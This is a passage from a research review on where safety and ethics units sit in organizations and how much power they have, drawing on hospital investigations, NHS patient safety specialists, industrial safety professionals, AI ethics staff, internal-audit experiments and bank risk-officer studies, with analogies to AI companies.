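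### The plan to put HSSIB inside a regulator

In 2025 the British government proposed to change HSSIB's placement again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, examined six organizations and looked for duplication among them. Dash found that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. The review recommended moving HSSIB's work into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects English hospitals and other care providers. The government accepted this and put the move into its Health Bill.

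The government argued in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) that hospitals would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. The investigators would form a distinct group within the Commission and keep their safe space, and the transfer would wait until the Commission had fixed its own problems. In the parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59*, the government argued that HSSIB "has been isolated, undermining its efficacy".

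The interviews by Peerally and colleagues partly support that argument. HSSIB puts pressure on the recipients of its recommendations mainly by publishing its reports and the replies to them, but the recipients worry more about enforcement and performance ratings. However, the Commission was one of the most frequent recipients of recommendations, so the move would have made investigators employees of a body they needed to criticize, as they had been at NHS England.

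Opponents were more concerned about information. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), patient safety managers feared a conflict between learning from mistakes and policing them, and doubted that staff would speak as freely to investigators who worked for the regulator, even with legal protections. The government dropped the plan in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords. On October 22, the Department of Health and Social Care updated its summary of the bill to say that HSSIB would keep its current status in legislation. HSSIB therefore remains independent but still can't enforce its recommendations.

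### Why the recommendations stay weak

Many researchers blame the method of investigation. Hospitals often use root cause analysis, which in practice tends to trace events back from the harm and stop at the people nearest to it. In the Australian sample, 39% of investigations used it, and only 1% used AcciMap, a method that also maps causes higher up, in management and government. The choice of method can limit which remedies investigators consider. In Hong Kong, panels attributed 30% of root causes to staff breaking the rules, although many of those staff had forgotten a step. Treating a forgotten step as rule-breaking makes a reminder look like a sensible remedy, and nobody asks why the step was so easy to forget.

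Lack of training and time may contribute too. The Hong Kong hospitals' last central training course in root cause analysis was in 2009, years before the investigations that Kwok and colleagues reviewed. Conradi said local investigators in England often did the work on top of another job, with little training, and sometimes investigated their own chain of management. Bowditch and colleagues cite aviation research in which human factors experts found 15 or 16 contributing factors per incident, compared with a median of two in the Australian hospitals. Finding more causes should at least give investigators more remedies to choose from.

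England's national investigators were full-time professionals who drew on methods such as AcciMap, yet almost all their recommendations were weak. Unless the grading is badly misleading, a better method, more training and more time are not enough to produce strong recommendations. The Swedish figures also show no clear benefit from more time, though they measure whether staff acted on recommendations rather than how strong the recommendations were. Staff acted on 45% of the recommendations from the shortest investigations, 37% of those from medium-length ones and 52% of those from the longest.

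Lack of authority fits more of the evidence. Several Hong Kong panels investigated cases in which a patient received a drug despite a known allergy. Staff had typed the allergy into a free-text box, so the software could not check it against the prescription. Some panels recommended converting these entries into a form the software could read, while others recommended training staff to check more carefully. All the public hospitals shared one record system, and changing it meant consulting committees at several levels and then testing whether the change would work, which Kwok and colleagues say usually took months, if not years. Meanwhile, the panel's colleagues might question its competence or complain that it was changing the whole system because of one person's mistake.

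Hospital chief executives had nominated those panels, but their backing was evidently not enough, because a chief executive could not order a change to software that every other hospital used. In Australia, too, Bowditch and colleagues suggest that organizations may discourage investigators from recommending anything beyond their own health service, and that managers short of money can find it hard to endorse investigators' recommendations.

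Still, nobody has tested this explanation by giving some investigators the power to order changes and comparing their recommendations with those of investigators without it. Investigators may also make some weak recommendations because they are realistic. Lea and colleagues suggest that hospital investigators probably concentrate on what they think they can change. A modest measure may protect more patients than an excellent one if the ward adopts it and a committee would never approve the alternative.

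An AI company has an advantage over most hospitals because it employs both the people who find problems with a model and the people who can retrain it. But the Hong Kong hospitals also had an in-house information technology department that could change the record system, and their investigators often recommended staff training instead.

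## What safety and ethics staff say about their own jobs

Hospital investigation reports contain recommendations, but they don't show what else safety staff do or whether anyone with power listens to them. Researchers have asked staff about this in English hospitals, hazardous industries and technology companies. The answers include details missing from an organization chart, such as how early colleagues bring a safety team into a project, but they are people's judgments of their own jobs, mostly from small samples.

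### A new safety job in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already had medication safety officers and device safety officers, but their mandates were narrow. *Professionalising patient safety?* (Martin, Pralat and colleagues, 2024) quotes an interviewee who wondered who was responsible for everything else, such as culture and incident reporting. Another said a national safety alert could go to someone very junior, whose colleagues would swap an old reagent (a chemical for laboratory tests) for a new one and think they had finished.

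In a 2019 strategy, NHS England introduced a new job, the patient safety specialist. It asked every NHS organization to name one or more specialists by late 2020, equivalent to at least one full-time senior position. The job changed the title, seniority and mandate of safety staff at the same time. Specialists would be responsible for safety across the whole organization, including its systems and culture, and would be senior enough to influence executives.

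The job's designers wanted safety work to become proactive. One of them contrasted the new approach with bureaucratic investigations that take months and finish after everyone has lost interest. Specialists would promote "systems thinking" (looking for causes in how the parts of an organization interact) and a "just culture" (in which staff can report a mistake without fear of unfair blame). They would also carry out national safety instructions, tell the national team what was going wrong locally, and learn from specialists elsewhere.

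Martin and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them in national roles connected with designing, introducing or overseeing the specialist's job. The interviewees expected specialists to need both rank and a willingness to challenge colleagues whose decisions made operational sense but might harm patients.

### Access to the board, but little time

The researchers then surveyed the specialists themselves, between December 2022 and March 2023. They reached 800 people by email, and 184 (23%) went on to the questionnaire. Most had the rank that NHS England wanted. Of those who answered the question, 72% agreed they could reach their organization's board when they needed to.

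Far fewer had enough time. NHS England's policy said the job should be full time, but only 16% of those who answered had at least 80% of their working time formally set aside for it, and 38% had none. Just over half said their organization didn't give them enough time. Many organizations had added the title to someone's existing job, sometimes without removing any of their other work. One respondent called it a "voluntary role on top of our job".

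Twenty respondents were the only specialist in their organization and had a day a week or less for the role. Part-time specialists may be enough where an organization has several, and 63% of respondents said theirs had at least one other.

Martin and colleagues also asked the specialists which three of nine national priorities were most important and which three took the most time. Embedding systems thinking and human factors was among the three most important for 64% of them, but among the three most time-consuming for only 40%. For moving toward a just culture, the figures were 54% and 26%. Improving the quality of incident reports took more time than its importance to the specialists would suggest. One specialist complained that executives cared about "counting incidents etc. rather than improvement".

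Access to the top of the organization was evidently not enough to secure time for preventive work. If the 72% with board access and the 38% without protected time are shares of the same group, between 10% and 38% of that group had access but no protected time. The published results do not show whether specialists with better access spent more time on prevention. That comparison would be better evidence of the effect of seniority than either percentage.

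The question about time is also fairly crude, since a task can be important without taking many hours. But that is a weak explanation for the little time reported for just culture, because changing how staff treat mistakes is slow work.

The low response rate makes all these percentages uncertain. The 56 people who reported no protected time were 38% of those who answered that question, but only 7% of the 800 specialists. The busiest specialists may have ignored the survey, which would make the results too positive, or the most frustrated may have been more likely to respond, which would make them too negative. NHS England had created the job and also sent out the survey link, which may have encouraged polite answers. There was no comparable earlier survey, so the results can't show whether specialists did more preventive work than the safety officers before them.

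The same job title meant different things in different organizations. Some specialists worked for integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in an area but do not deliver it. Among these specialists, 28% disagreed that they could make a positive difference, compared with 11% in organizations that treat patients. One specialist at a board said nobody had ever defined the role for organizations like theirs. The gap is suggestive, but only ten people in each group disagreed.

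Interviewees disagreed somewhat about how closely specialists should be involved in daily work. One warned that specialists who ran investigations themselves would "always just be feeding the beast" and never lead. Another thought that going to the ward after an incident was among the most important things a specialist could do. A respondent whom managers often sent to wards after serious incidents said these visits sometimes led to six to eight weeks of improvement work. Responding to incidents can therefore lead to prevention if the specialist has time for the follow-up work.

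### Safety work and the safety of work

Industrial companies have employed full-time safety professionals for much longer than AI labs have. David Provan had been one for 15 years when cost pressure forced him to cut more than half of his team. He began to wonder what a safety team contributes, and went to a university to study the question.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) draws on monthly interviews with 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals over six months, and on more than 240 hours of observation by one of the researchers. This is a better method than a single survey because the researchers could ask people what a particular task was for while they still remembered doing it.

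They sorted the tasks into four categories:

- **Demonstrated:** showing people outside the work, such as a regulator or client, that it is safe.
- **Social:** letting people show that they care about safety, for example by opening a meeting with a short "safety moment".
- **Administrative:** running the safety management system, including its data, documents and reports.
- **Physical:** changing the work itself, including its tools, equipment and surroundings.

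The professionals concentrated on the first three. Provan and colleagues found no work aimed at reducing risk to workers, which the professionals found organizationally difficult. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice.

The study draws on a distinction from *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) between "safety work", which is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injuries, but Rae and Provan argue that it is mostly a performance. By this definition, an AI company's published safety report is safety work. It makes the model safer only if somebody changes the model, its safeguards or its use as a result.

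*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, gives the example of a "Take 5", a quick look for hazards before starting a job. Once a company requires a written record, the task can become filling in the form. An apprentice completes it in the truck while the rest of the crew sets up, and then everyone initials it. Provan had also come across a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a nontoxic product.

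Provan and Rae object to such paperwork mainly because it takes time from other safety work. Rae described supervisors who used to spend the whole day with their teams but now spent half of it preparing documents for the next day. A new law can similarly lead safety staff to stop looking for hazards and start making sure that the company has the right records. Provan and Rae would keep rules such as wearing a harness at height, but they want companies and regulators to ask whether each document changes anything about the work.

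Safety staff may also produce paperwork because they have little power to make other decisions. In *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, from Safety Labs by Slice, Provan says that safety professionals usually have no say in which contractor the company hires, how it designs a work site or how many people it puts on a shift. They may decide how to classify an incident or what safety training the staff need, and some can sign off on a project at certain milestones. Giving them authority over every decision that affects safety would in effect make the head of safety the chief executive, so he advises them to rely mainly on influence.

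His advice could lead safety professionals to grant too many exceptions. In one of his examples, a project has met nine of the ten requirements for its next milestone, and waiting for the tenth would ruin its budget. If the missing item isn't a serious risk, Provan would have the safety professional sign off and gain the team's goodwill. That is sensible in a single case, but NASA's managers also had a reason for each of the thousands of waivers under which the shuttle was flying in 2003. A safety professional who builds influence by granting exceptions needs a way to tell when they have granted too many.

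Influence is also hard for an employer to see. A senior safety manager told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was about 20 conversations a week that spread information and prevented problems. The company could not see these conversations, but it noticed when a report was a day late. Perrow thought human factors engineers were under pressure to emphasize what they could quantify, and this manager was under similar pressure to produce work the company could see. Provan recommends leaving half the week free for walking around and talking to people, but most safety professionals tell him that is impossible.

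Twelve people are too few to represent a profession, and Provan now advises companies on changing their safety work, so he has a stake in the diagnosis. Broader evidence supports part of it. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. More than 60% of respondents in every country performed the same 22 tasks, which included checking compliance, writing procedures and investigating accidents. They also assessed workplace risks, so their work was not limited to paperwork and past accidents. The same review found no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organizations' safety, either because they have little effect or because hardly anyone has measured it well.

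### Ethics staff and the product team

Large technology companies began hiring people to work on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics" in the late 2010s. Interviews with these staff date from 2023 or earlier, and many concern unfair treatment of some groups of users, misinformation and opaque algorithms, rather than the severe risks in frontier safety frameworks. But the staff faced the familiar problem of persuading product teams to change things that those teams wanted to launch.

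Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects. They distinguished common practices from emerging ones and from those interviewees hoped for. Most commonly, companies reacted to outside pressure and nobody was clearly accountable for problems. Proactively finding and fixing problems was an emerging practice. The researchers discussed early findings with people at a machine learning conference, who recommended giving veto power to staff at several levels of a company.

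*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who did not specialize in ethics. Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money and were reluctant to delay a launch. Ethics staff had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, where they could influence its direction. Often, though, a team consulted them when it had already trained the model and was about to deploy it.

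Performance targets made matters worse. One intern had to find out whether making a platform slightly slower or harder to use would cost the company less than the harm it might prevent. The company wanted proof, but the intern never saw any strong enough. User engagement targets didn't require such proof, so they took priority.

Frequent reorganizations were another obstacle. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships for their influence, so each reorganization could destroy some of it. Moving a safety unit could therefore weaken it even if the new placement is better, and a comparison made soon after the move could make the new placement look worse than it is.

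Speaking up could also be risky. One worker, whom the researchers call Dave, started the AI ethics program at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one to find a problem just before a launch, and he saw no protection for anyone who had to report it.

### Finding problems and fixing them

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), the most detailed of these studies, is based on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses. The interviewees had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem need not interfere with anyone's plans, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature.

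One team got a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, so engineers would see the result of every test. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," a participant said. Another participant joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

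Many of these teams already sat inside product or engineering departments, often in groups that built shared machine learning tools. Teams that knew more about upcoming products could plan their work better. But one participant recalled that their team had engineers, designers and product managers and no product, so it had to look for projects that would accept its help. This is some evidence that placing a team close to engineering is not enough. Perrow and Leveson would probably say that these teams were close to engineering in general but not close enough to particular design decisions.

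Because they arrived late, the staff also proposed weaker remedies. One participant found that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so this participant concentrated on changes that were still possible then. Asking a team to collect new training data would have been more thorough but probably useless. Hospital investigators may recommend staff training for the same reason. Late fixes could also be careless. One company added a list of blocked terms just before public demonstrations of its upcoming products, and the list broke other systems.

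### Bargaining power at the release gate

Ethics staff had more negotiating power at companies with a formal release process. Companies with established programs required product teams to document their tests and the possible harms, and to pass several reviews before launch. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before release and schedule slower ones for later versions. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to suspect a team of picking only its best results.

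These reviews were sometimes optional at first. One participant remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part in a process that leaders later made compulsory. Product teams came to expect the review, as they did privacy and security reviews, so they had to think about possible harms in advance.

If that is right, a unit at the release gate can influence design without attending design meetings, because designers will try to avoid objections they can predict. This would partly answer Leveson's complaint that reviewers arrive too late. But it works only for hazards that designers know the reviewers will look for, and the interviews don't show how many designs changed because of it.

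A formal process did not settle every argument. The participant who was told that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with well-defined release procedures. That participant also described a dispute over a content-generation product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team considered the feature exciting and refused. The team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the product.

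Some ethics staff did not want the final say. Many of those interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues thought their main contribution was accurate information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. Giving ethics staff the power to block launches might change little if they think the decision belongs to someone else.

### Which problems staff could argue for

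Ethics staff were most persuasive when they presented a problem as a legal risk, a flaw in the product or a crisis. A lawyer who said that regulation required a change could get it made however many executives objected. A worker whom Ali and colleagues call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. In a crisis, such as an election or a public scandal, staff could quickly make changes that managers would otherwise have resisted.

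Legal and product priorities affected which risks staff worked on. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to get work done if no legal risk was involved and the work made the product perform worse. Another participant's team worked on explaining algorithms to users until the company moved the team to legal compliance. An engineer wanted to improve local content that would help people take part in civic life, but the product team objected that this content was too small a share of the platform to affect its main targets.

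These cases are better evidence than the hospital or industrial studies of how teams choose which risks to address. They support Hopkins's worry that a business unit will neglect hazards that are expensive for it to fix. They also show how a mandate can shrink without anyone rewriting it. Staff learn which proposals succeed and stop making the others, so the team's completed projects may eventually be mistaken for its original mandate.

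A crisis can have the opposite effect. One engineer built a tool to distinguish types of sensitive content during unrest or elections, and it grew into a broader project. So some of the work outlasted the emergency, although Woods would expect managers' interest to fade.

### Different shortages in different sectors

Staff in all three sectors said they could not do enough preventive work, but for different reasons. Hospital specialists could usually reach the board but lacked time. Industrial safety professionals worked full time but made few decisions and spent much of their time demonstrating safety to others. Ethics staff had time to measure problems, but product managers decided whether to fix them. Moving any of these people closer to the chief executive would not directly solve these problems. A hospital specialist might benefit more from two protected days a week, and an ethics team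 from the power to require a change.

Some of the contrast may come from differences in what the researchers asked. Martin and colleagues asked hospital specialists how much time they had. Ali and colleagues told participants they were interested in organizational barriers to AI ethics work, so participants naturally talked about barriers. Nobody has given the same questionnaire to safety staff in all three sectors.

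People on opposite sides of a negotiation can also give incompatible accounts. Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticized the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. A researcher would hear about few problems from directors like Siva and many from the fairness team, but could not use either set of interviews to count them.

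Many ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Someone who says that a manager ignored a warning may not know that the manager considered it and had another reason to refuse, and someone who takes credit for a change may not know that an engineer had already planned it. Checking either account would require the design records from before and after the advice.

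Interview studies also miss the people who decline to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined, citing nondisclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, among other reasons. Staff with the worst experiences may have been the least free to describe them. Ahlawat and colleagues excluded legal and policy teams because they wanted people close to the product, so their study can't show whether ethics staff would have achieved more or less in the legal department.

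*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management jobs. It reports that product managers saw themselves as guardrails rather than gatekeepers in ethical decisions about generative AI. They were held back by uncertainty about what responsible AI requires and a sense that responsibility was spread among many people. Where leaders were committed and the organization had principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. That figure may overstate leaders' influence, because managers who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice their leaders' commitment or to join companies that have it.

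Research on these jobs has relied heavily on what people say. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments. The review found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but training and organizational support remained uneven, so the older complaints are not entirely out of date.

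### What researchers have asked AI safety staff since 2025

Recent interviews with staff at frontier AI companies have mostly been about the technology rather than the interviewees' jobs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. The questions were about AI systems that can do AI research, and 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

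One prediction is relevant to ethics staff's comments on release reviews. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Many reasoned that selling such a model would help competitors or use up computing power the company needed for its own research. Others thought companies would have to release their best models to earn money and satisfy investors.

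If companies do keep these models to themselves, a safety team whose power depends on approving public releases may have no release to delay. To give the team the same bargaining power, the company would need an approval step before its own staff start using the model. Field and colleagues did not ask whether safety teams had such a step, or how they would use it.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports on a survey of and interviews with AI safety and ethics researchers about research with human participants. The researchers ranked lack of time as the biggest practical barrier to such research, ahead of funding and access to participants. Some also described mentors who opposed it or leaders who did not recognize its value. These complaints resemble the hospital specialists' complaint, but they concern one kind of research rather than the work of company safety teams. The barriers may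 still affect which hazards researchers find. For instance, emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to study without studying the people who use it.

Public statements by former AI company employees are another source, but they come mainly from people who were unhappy enough to leave and free to talk. Repeated surveys, like Boeing's surveys of its unit members, may be a better way to learn about employees who stay. An AI company could ask its testers whether anyone had interfered with their work, how often they had recommended changes to a model, and whether anyone had made those changes.

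## Experiments and statistics on reporting lines

Experiments can show how small decisions depend on whom people report to. Researchers give experienced professionals the same problem, vary whom they answer to, and compare their judgments. Interviews can show how safety staff see their jobs, but not how the same people would have acted under a different boss.

### Auditors with different bosses

Accounting researchers have run several such experiments on internal auditors, whose function Schuett would copy at AI companies. The standard advice is for internal auditors to report to the board's audit committee rather than to management. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) examined this advice in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* and noted that nobody had systematically tested its benefits.

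In one experiment, 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Some reported to management and others to the audit committee, and the researchers also varied how high the risk was. The auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, so they gave the committee lower risk ratings. This is the opposite of what the advice to have auditors report to the committee would predict. One possible reason is that managers can deal with a problem quietly, while a committee may question the managers the auditor works with every day.

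Boyle (2012) got a contrary result in *The Effects of Internal Audit Report Type and Reporting Relationship*. Practicing internal auditors rated the risk that a company's controls would fail, and their ratings were higher when the chief auditor reported mainly to the committee's chair rather than to management. Their ratings of fraud risk were also higher, but that difference was only marginally significant.

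The results may differ because different people had to deliver the bad news. The auditors in the experiment by Norman and colleagues reported directly to the committee. Boyle changed the chief auditor's boss, and a chief auditor would normally relay the other auditors' findings to the committee. If this guess is right, a tester at an AI company might be franker with a safety chief who reports to the board than with the board itself.

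Boyle also varied whether the auditors' work led to a public report. Fraud ratings were higher when the auditors vouched for the company's controls in that report than when they only described their activities or when there was no public report. The prospect of publicly vouching for the controls thus had a clearer effect on fraud ratings than the reporting line did.

### Promotions and blind spots

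Reporting lines include control over promotions, which may matter more than who receives the auditor's findings. Some companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) asked 79 auditors from the gaming industry to rate the risks of a proposed investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed. When internal audit was a training ground, auditors who reported to senior management rated the risks closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the ratings did not differ significantly by reporting line.

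The auditors gave the committee more favorable recommendations on the investment than they gave management, so reporting to the committee did not make them tougher overall. This surprised the researchers, but Norman and colleagues found a similar result.

Other experiments on promotions have had conflicting results. *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised* (Rose, Rose and Norman, 2013) studied whether 74 auditors would resist managers who wanted to count revenue aggressively. According to Hoos and colleagues, the auditors were less objective when they expected to become senior managers, and also when the audit committee had more power. But *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) found no significant difference between career auditors and those in training for management. Reporting to the committee's chair rather than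 the chief financial officer did not significantly change that comparison.

Only one of these experiments addresses which problems auditors raise. In *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency*, Gramling and Schneider (2018) asked internal auditors whether a flaw in a company's controls was a "material weakness", the formal label for a serious one. The auditors were somewhat less likely to apply the label to a flaw in a particular process when management, rather than the audit committee, had the main influence over them. They were also less likely to apply it to a poor "tone at the top" than to a process flaw. Gramling and Schneider warn that auditors overseen by the committee may underreport weaknesses in the committee itself. By analogy, a safety unit that reports to an AI company's research director might underreport problems with research decisions, and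 one that reports to the board might underreport problems with the board.

The participants had no pay or job at stake, as Gramling and Schneider acknowledge, so a real boss might influence them more than these experiments suggest. James's *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention* surveyed lending officers, who thought in-house auditors offered less protection against fraudulent accounts if they reported to senior management than if they reported only to the audit committee. The survey measured lenders' trust in auditors rather than the auditors' work.

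### Infection control in American hospitals

A much larger comparison comes from hospitals, where the outcome measured was harm to patients. The Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) tested whether programs to control infections caught in hospital had worked. Its researchers selected 338 US hospitals at random and estimated infection rates among 339,044 patients admitted in 1970 and in 1975–76. *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) reported the results for infections of the urinary tract, surgical wounds, lungs and blood.

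The effective programs had four components:

- organized work on detecting and controlling infections;
- a trained and effective infection control physician;
- one infection control nurse for every 250 beds;
- a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons.

Haley and colleagues estimated that programs with these components reduced their hospitals' infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programs, the overall rate rose by 18% from 1970 to 1976. Few hospitals had very effective programs, so only 6% of the country's roughly 2 million hospital infections were being prevented. Adopting such programs in every hospital could have prevented another 26%.

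None of the four components is a reporting line. The number of nurses per bed measures staffing, and the physician's training measures skill. A hospital could have all four components whether its infection control nurse reported to the chief executive, the head of nursing or the laboratory. A powerful boss might help a program get funding for its nurses, but the estimate would be the same if the funding had come from somewhere else.

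Feedback to surgeons comes closest to placement, because it connects the program with the people whose work it is trying to change. It also shows how work at the response stage can lead to prevention, since staff count infections that have already happened and surgeons can use the figures to change how they treat the next patient. SENIC's researchers designed the study around this idea. *The usefulness of a conceptual model* describes their model, which emphasizes preventing infections by improving patient care.

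Nevertheless, the share of hospitals that told surgeons their own infection rates fell from 19% to 13%, according to *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985). The share with programs that could prevent infections rose for the other three types of infection but not for surgical wound infections. Nationwide, the share of infections prevented rose from 6% to only 9%. Hospitals were improving their programs while dropping the part most likely to cause arguments with surgeons, though the figures do not show why.

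SENIC's researchers did not assign infection control programs to hospitals, so the hospitals that paid for enough infection control nurses may also have had newer buildings or better surgeons. Haley and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of hospitals and patients, but only for those they had measured.

### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

The most direct statistics on reporting lines come from banks. Large banks publish details of how they manage risk, and the financial crisis tested all of them at about the same time. Many have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the bank.

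Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 US banks, but could establish the risk officer's reporting line for only 85, mostly large ones. They used each bank's arrangements in 2006, which losses in the crisis could not have caused, and compared the banks' stock returns from July 2007 through December 2008.

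After adjustment for size, capital and other characteristics, estimated stock returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at other banks. They were about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. These differences are very large, given that the 85 banks' stocks lost 26% on average. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern. Having the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no significant difference to stock returns.

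The main estimates depend on few banks. Seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. In a group of six, one bank losing 90% of its value instead of 30% would lower the average return by ten percentage points. The researchers also fitted 16 explanatory variables to those 85 banks, and one of their checks fitted 24 variables to 54 banks. The results held up in the checks, but each one reused the same few banks.

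Most of the banks in the comparison had neither arrangement. Aebi and colleagues say that before the crisis the vast majority of banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive therefore had worse returns than banks that usually had a less senior risk manager under the chief financial officer. This is evidence against Hopkins's proposal for a chief risk officer under the chief executive, but it is weak because it rests on only six banks.

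Their figures on risk committees, groups of directors who oversee risk, suggest that what a committee does matters more than whether it exists. Having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with returns nearly five points higher. A committee would therefore have to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average committee met four times.

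Banks choose their own structures, so cautious directors could account for both the reporting line and the better returns. Economists often deal with this selection problem by finding an "instrument", something that changes the structure and affects the outcome only through that change. Aebi and colleagues say no valid instruments were available.

### An index of risk-management strength

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They combined six facts about each company into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four are whether the company has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the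 board committee that oversees risk has an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it meets more often than average. The index doesn't include who the risk officer reports to.

The study's main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's stock on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk 5.4% lower in one comparison and 13.2% lower in another. For a bank with the average tail risk of 4.7%, those differences are equivalent to a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

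Ellul and Yerramilli write that selection could distort these results in either direction. Cautious banks might choose both low risk and strong controls, which would exaggerate the effect of the controls. Or banks that plan to take large risks might invest in strong controls first, which would hide the effect.

Researchers used banks' responses to Russia's 1998 financial crisis to test whether differences in risk controls reflect banks' need to manage risk or their culture. If risky banks used controls to manage their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their controls the most. They did not, and their controls remained weaker than other banks' in later years. This looks more like a lasting difference in culture, so a simple comparison of banks probably overstates what strong risk management achieves.

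To try to remove this distortion, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any feature of the bank that stays the same. This comparison produced the 13.2% figure. But a new chief executive could strengthen the controls and cut risk at the same time. So they also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000, and again found lower risk at banks with a higher index. This method works only if nothing else that affected banks of that size also changed their later risk. They conclude that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result, but that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

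### A law that forced banks to change

In 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law as a natural experiment because it forced some banks to change their risk oversight.

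They made two comparisons using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. First, they compared changes in risk at banks that the law forced to act with changes at banks that already complied. Both groups faced the other new banking rules, so the effects of those rules should largely cancel out. Second, they compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar except for what the law required of them.

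The committees had no detectable effect on risk in either comparison. The first comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased risk, and the second found no effect. Risk fell substantially after the law passed, so a simple comparison of banks before and after they appointed a risk officer could have made the officer appear responsible for the drop. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also concludes there is no evidence of a causal effect.

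Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a risk officer reduced risk, not whether one reporting line was better than another. They could not tell whether each officer really reported to the chief executive and the committee as the law required. Because few banks were near each threshold, they could also have missed a modest effect. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give that person little power, so a company that wants a risk officer might benefit more from having one.

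Hiring a risk officer could also make a bank less cautious. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring one. Pernell and colleagues attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. An AI company might similarly train a riskier model because a safety unit will test it later.

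### How far the results agree

| Study | What differed | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Auditors reported to the audit committee or management | Fraud risk ratings | Lower for the committee |
| Boyle | Chief auditor reported to the committee's chair or management | Control and fraud risk ratings | Higher under the chair, though only marginally for fraud |
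| Hoos and colleagues | Reporting line, and whether audit was a training ground | Risk ratings and investment advice | Ratings varied by reporting line only in a training ground |
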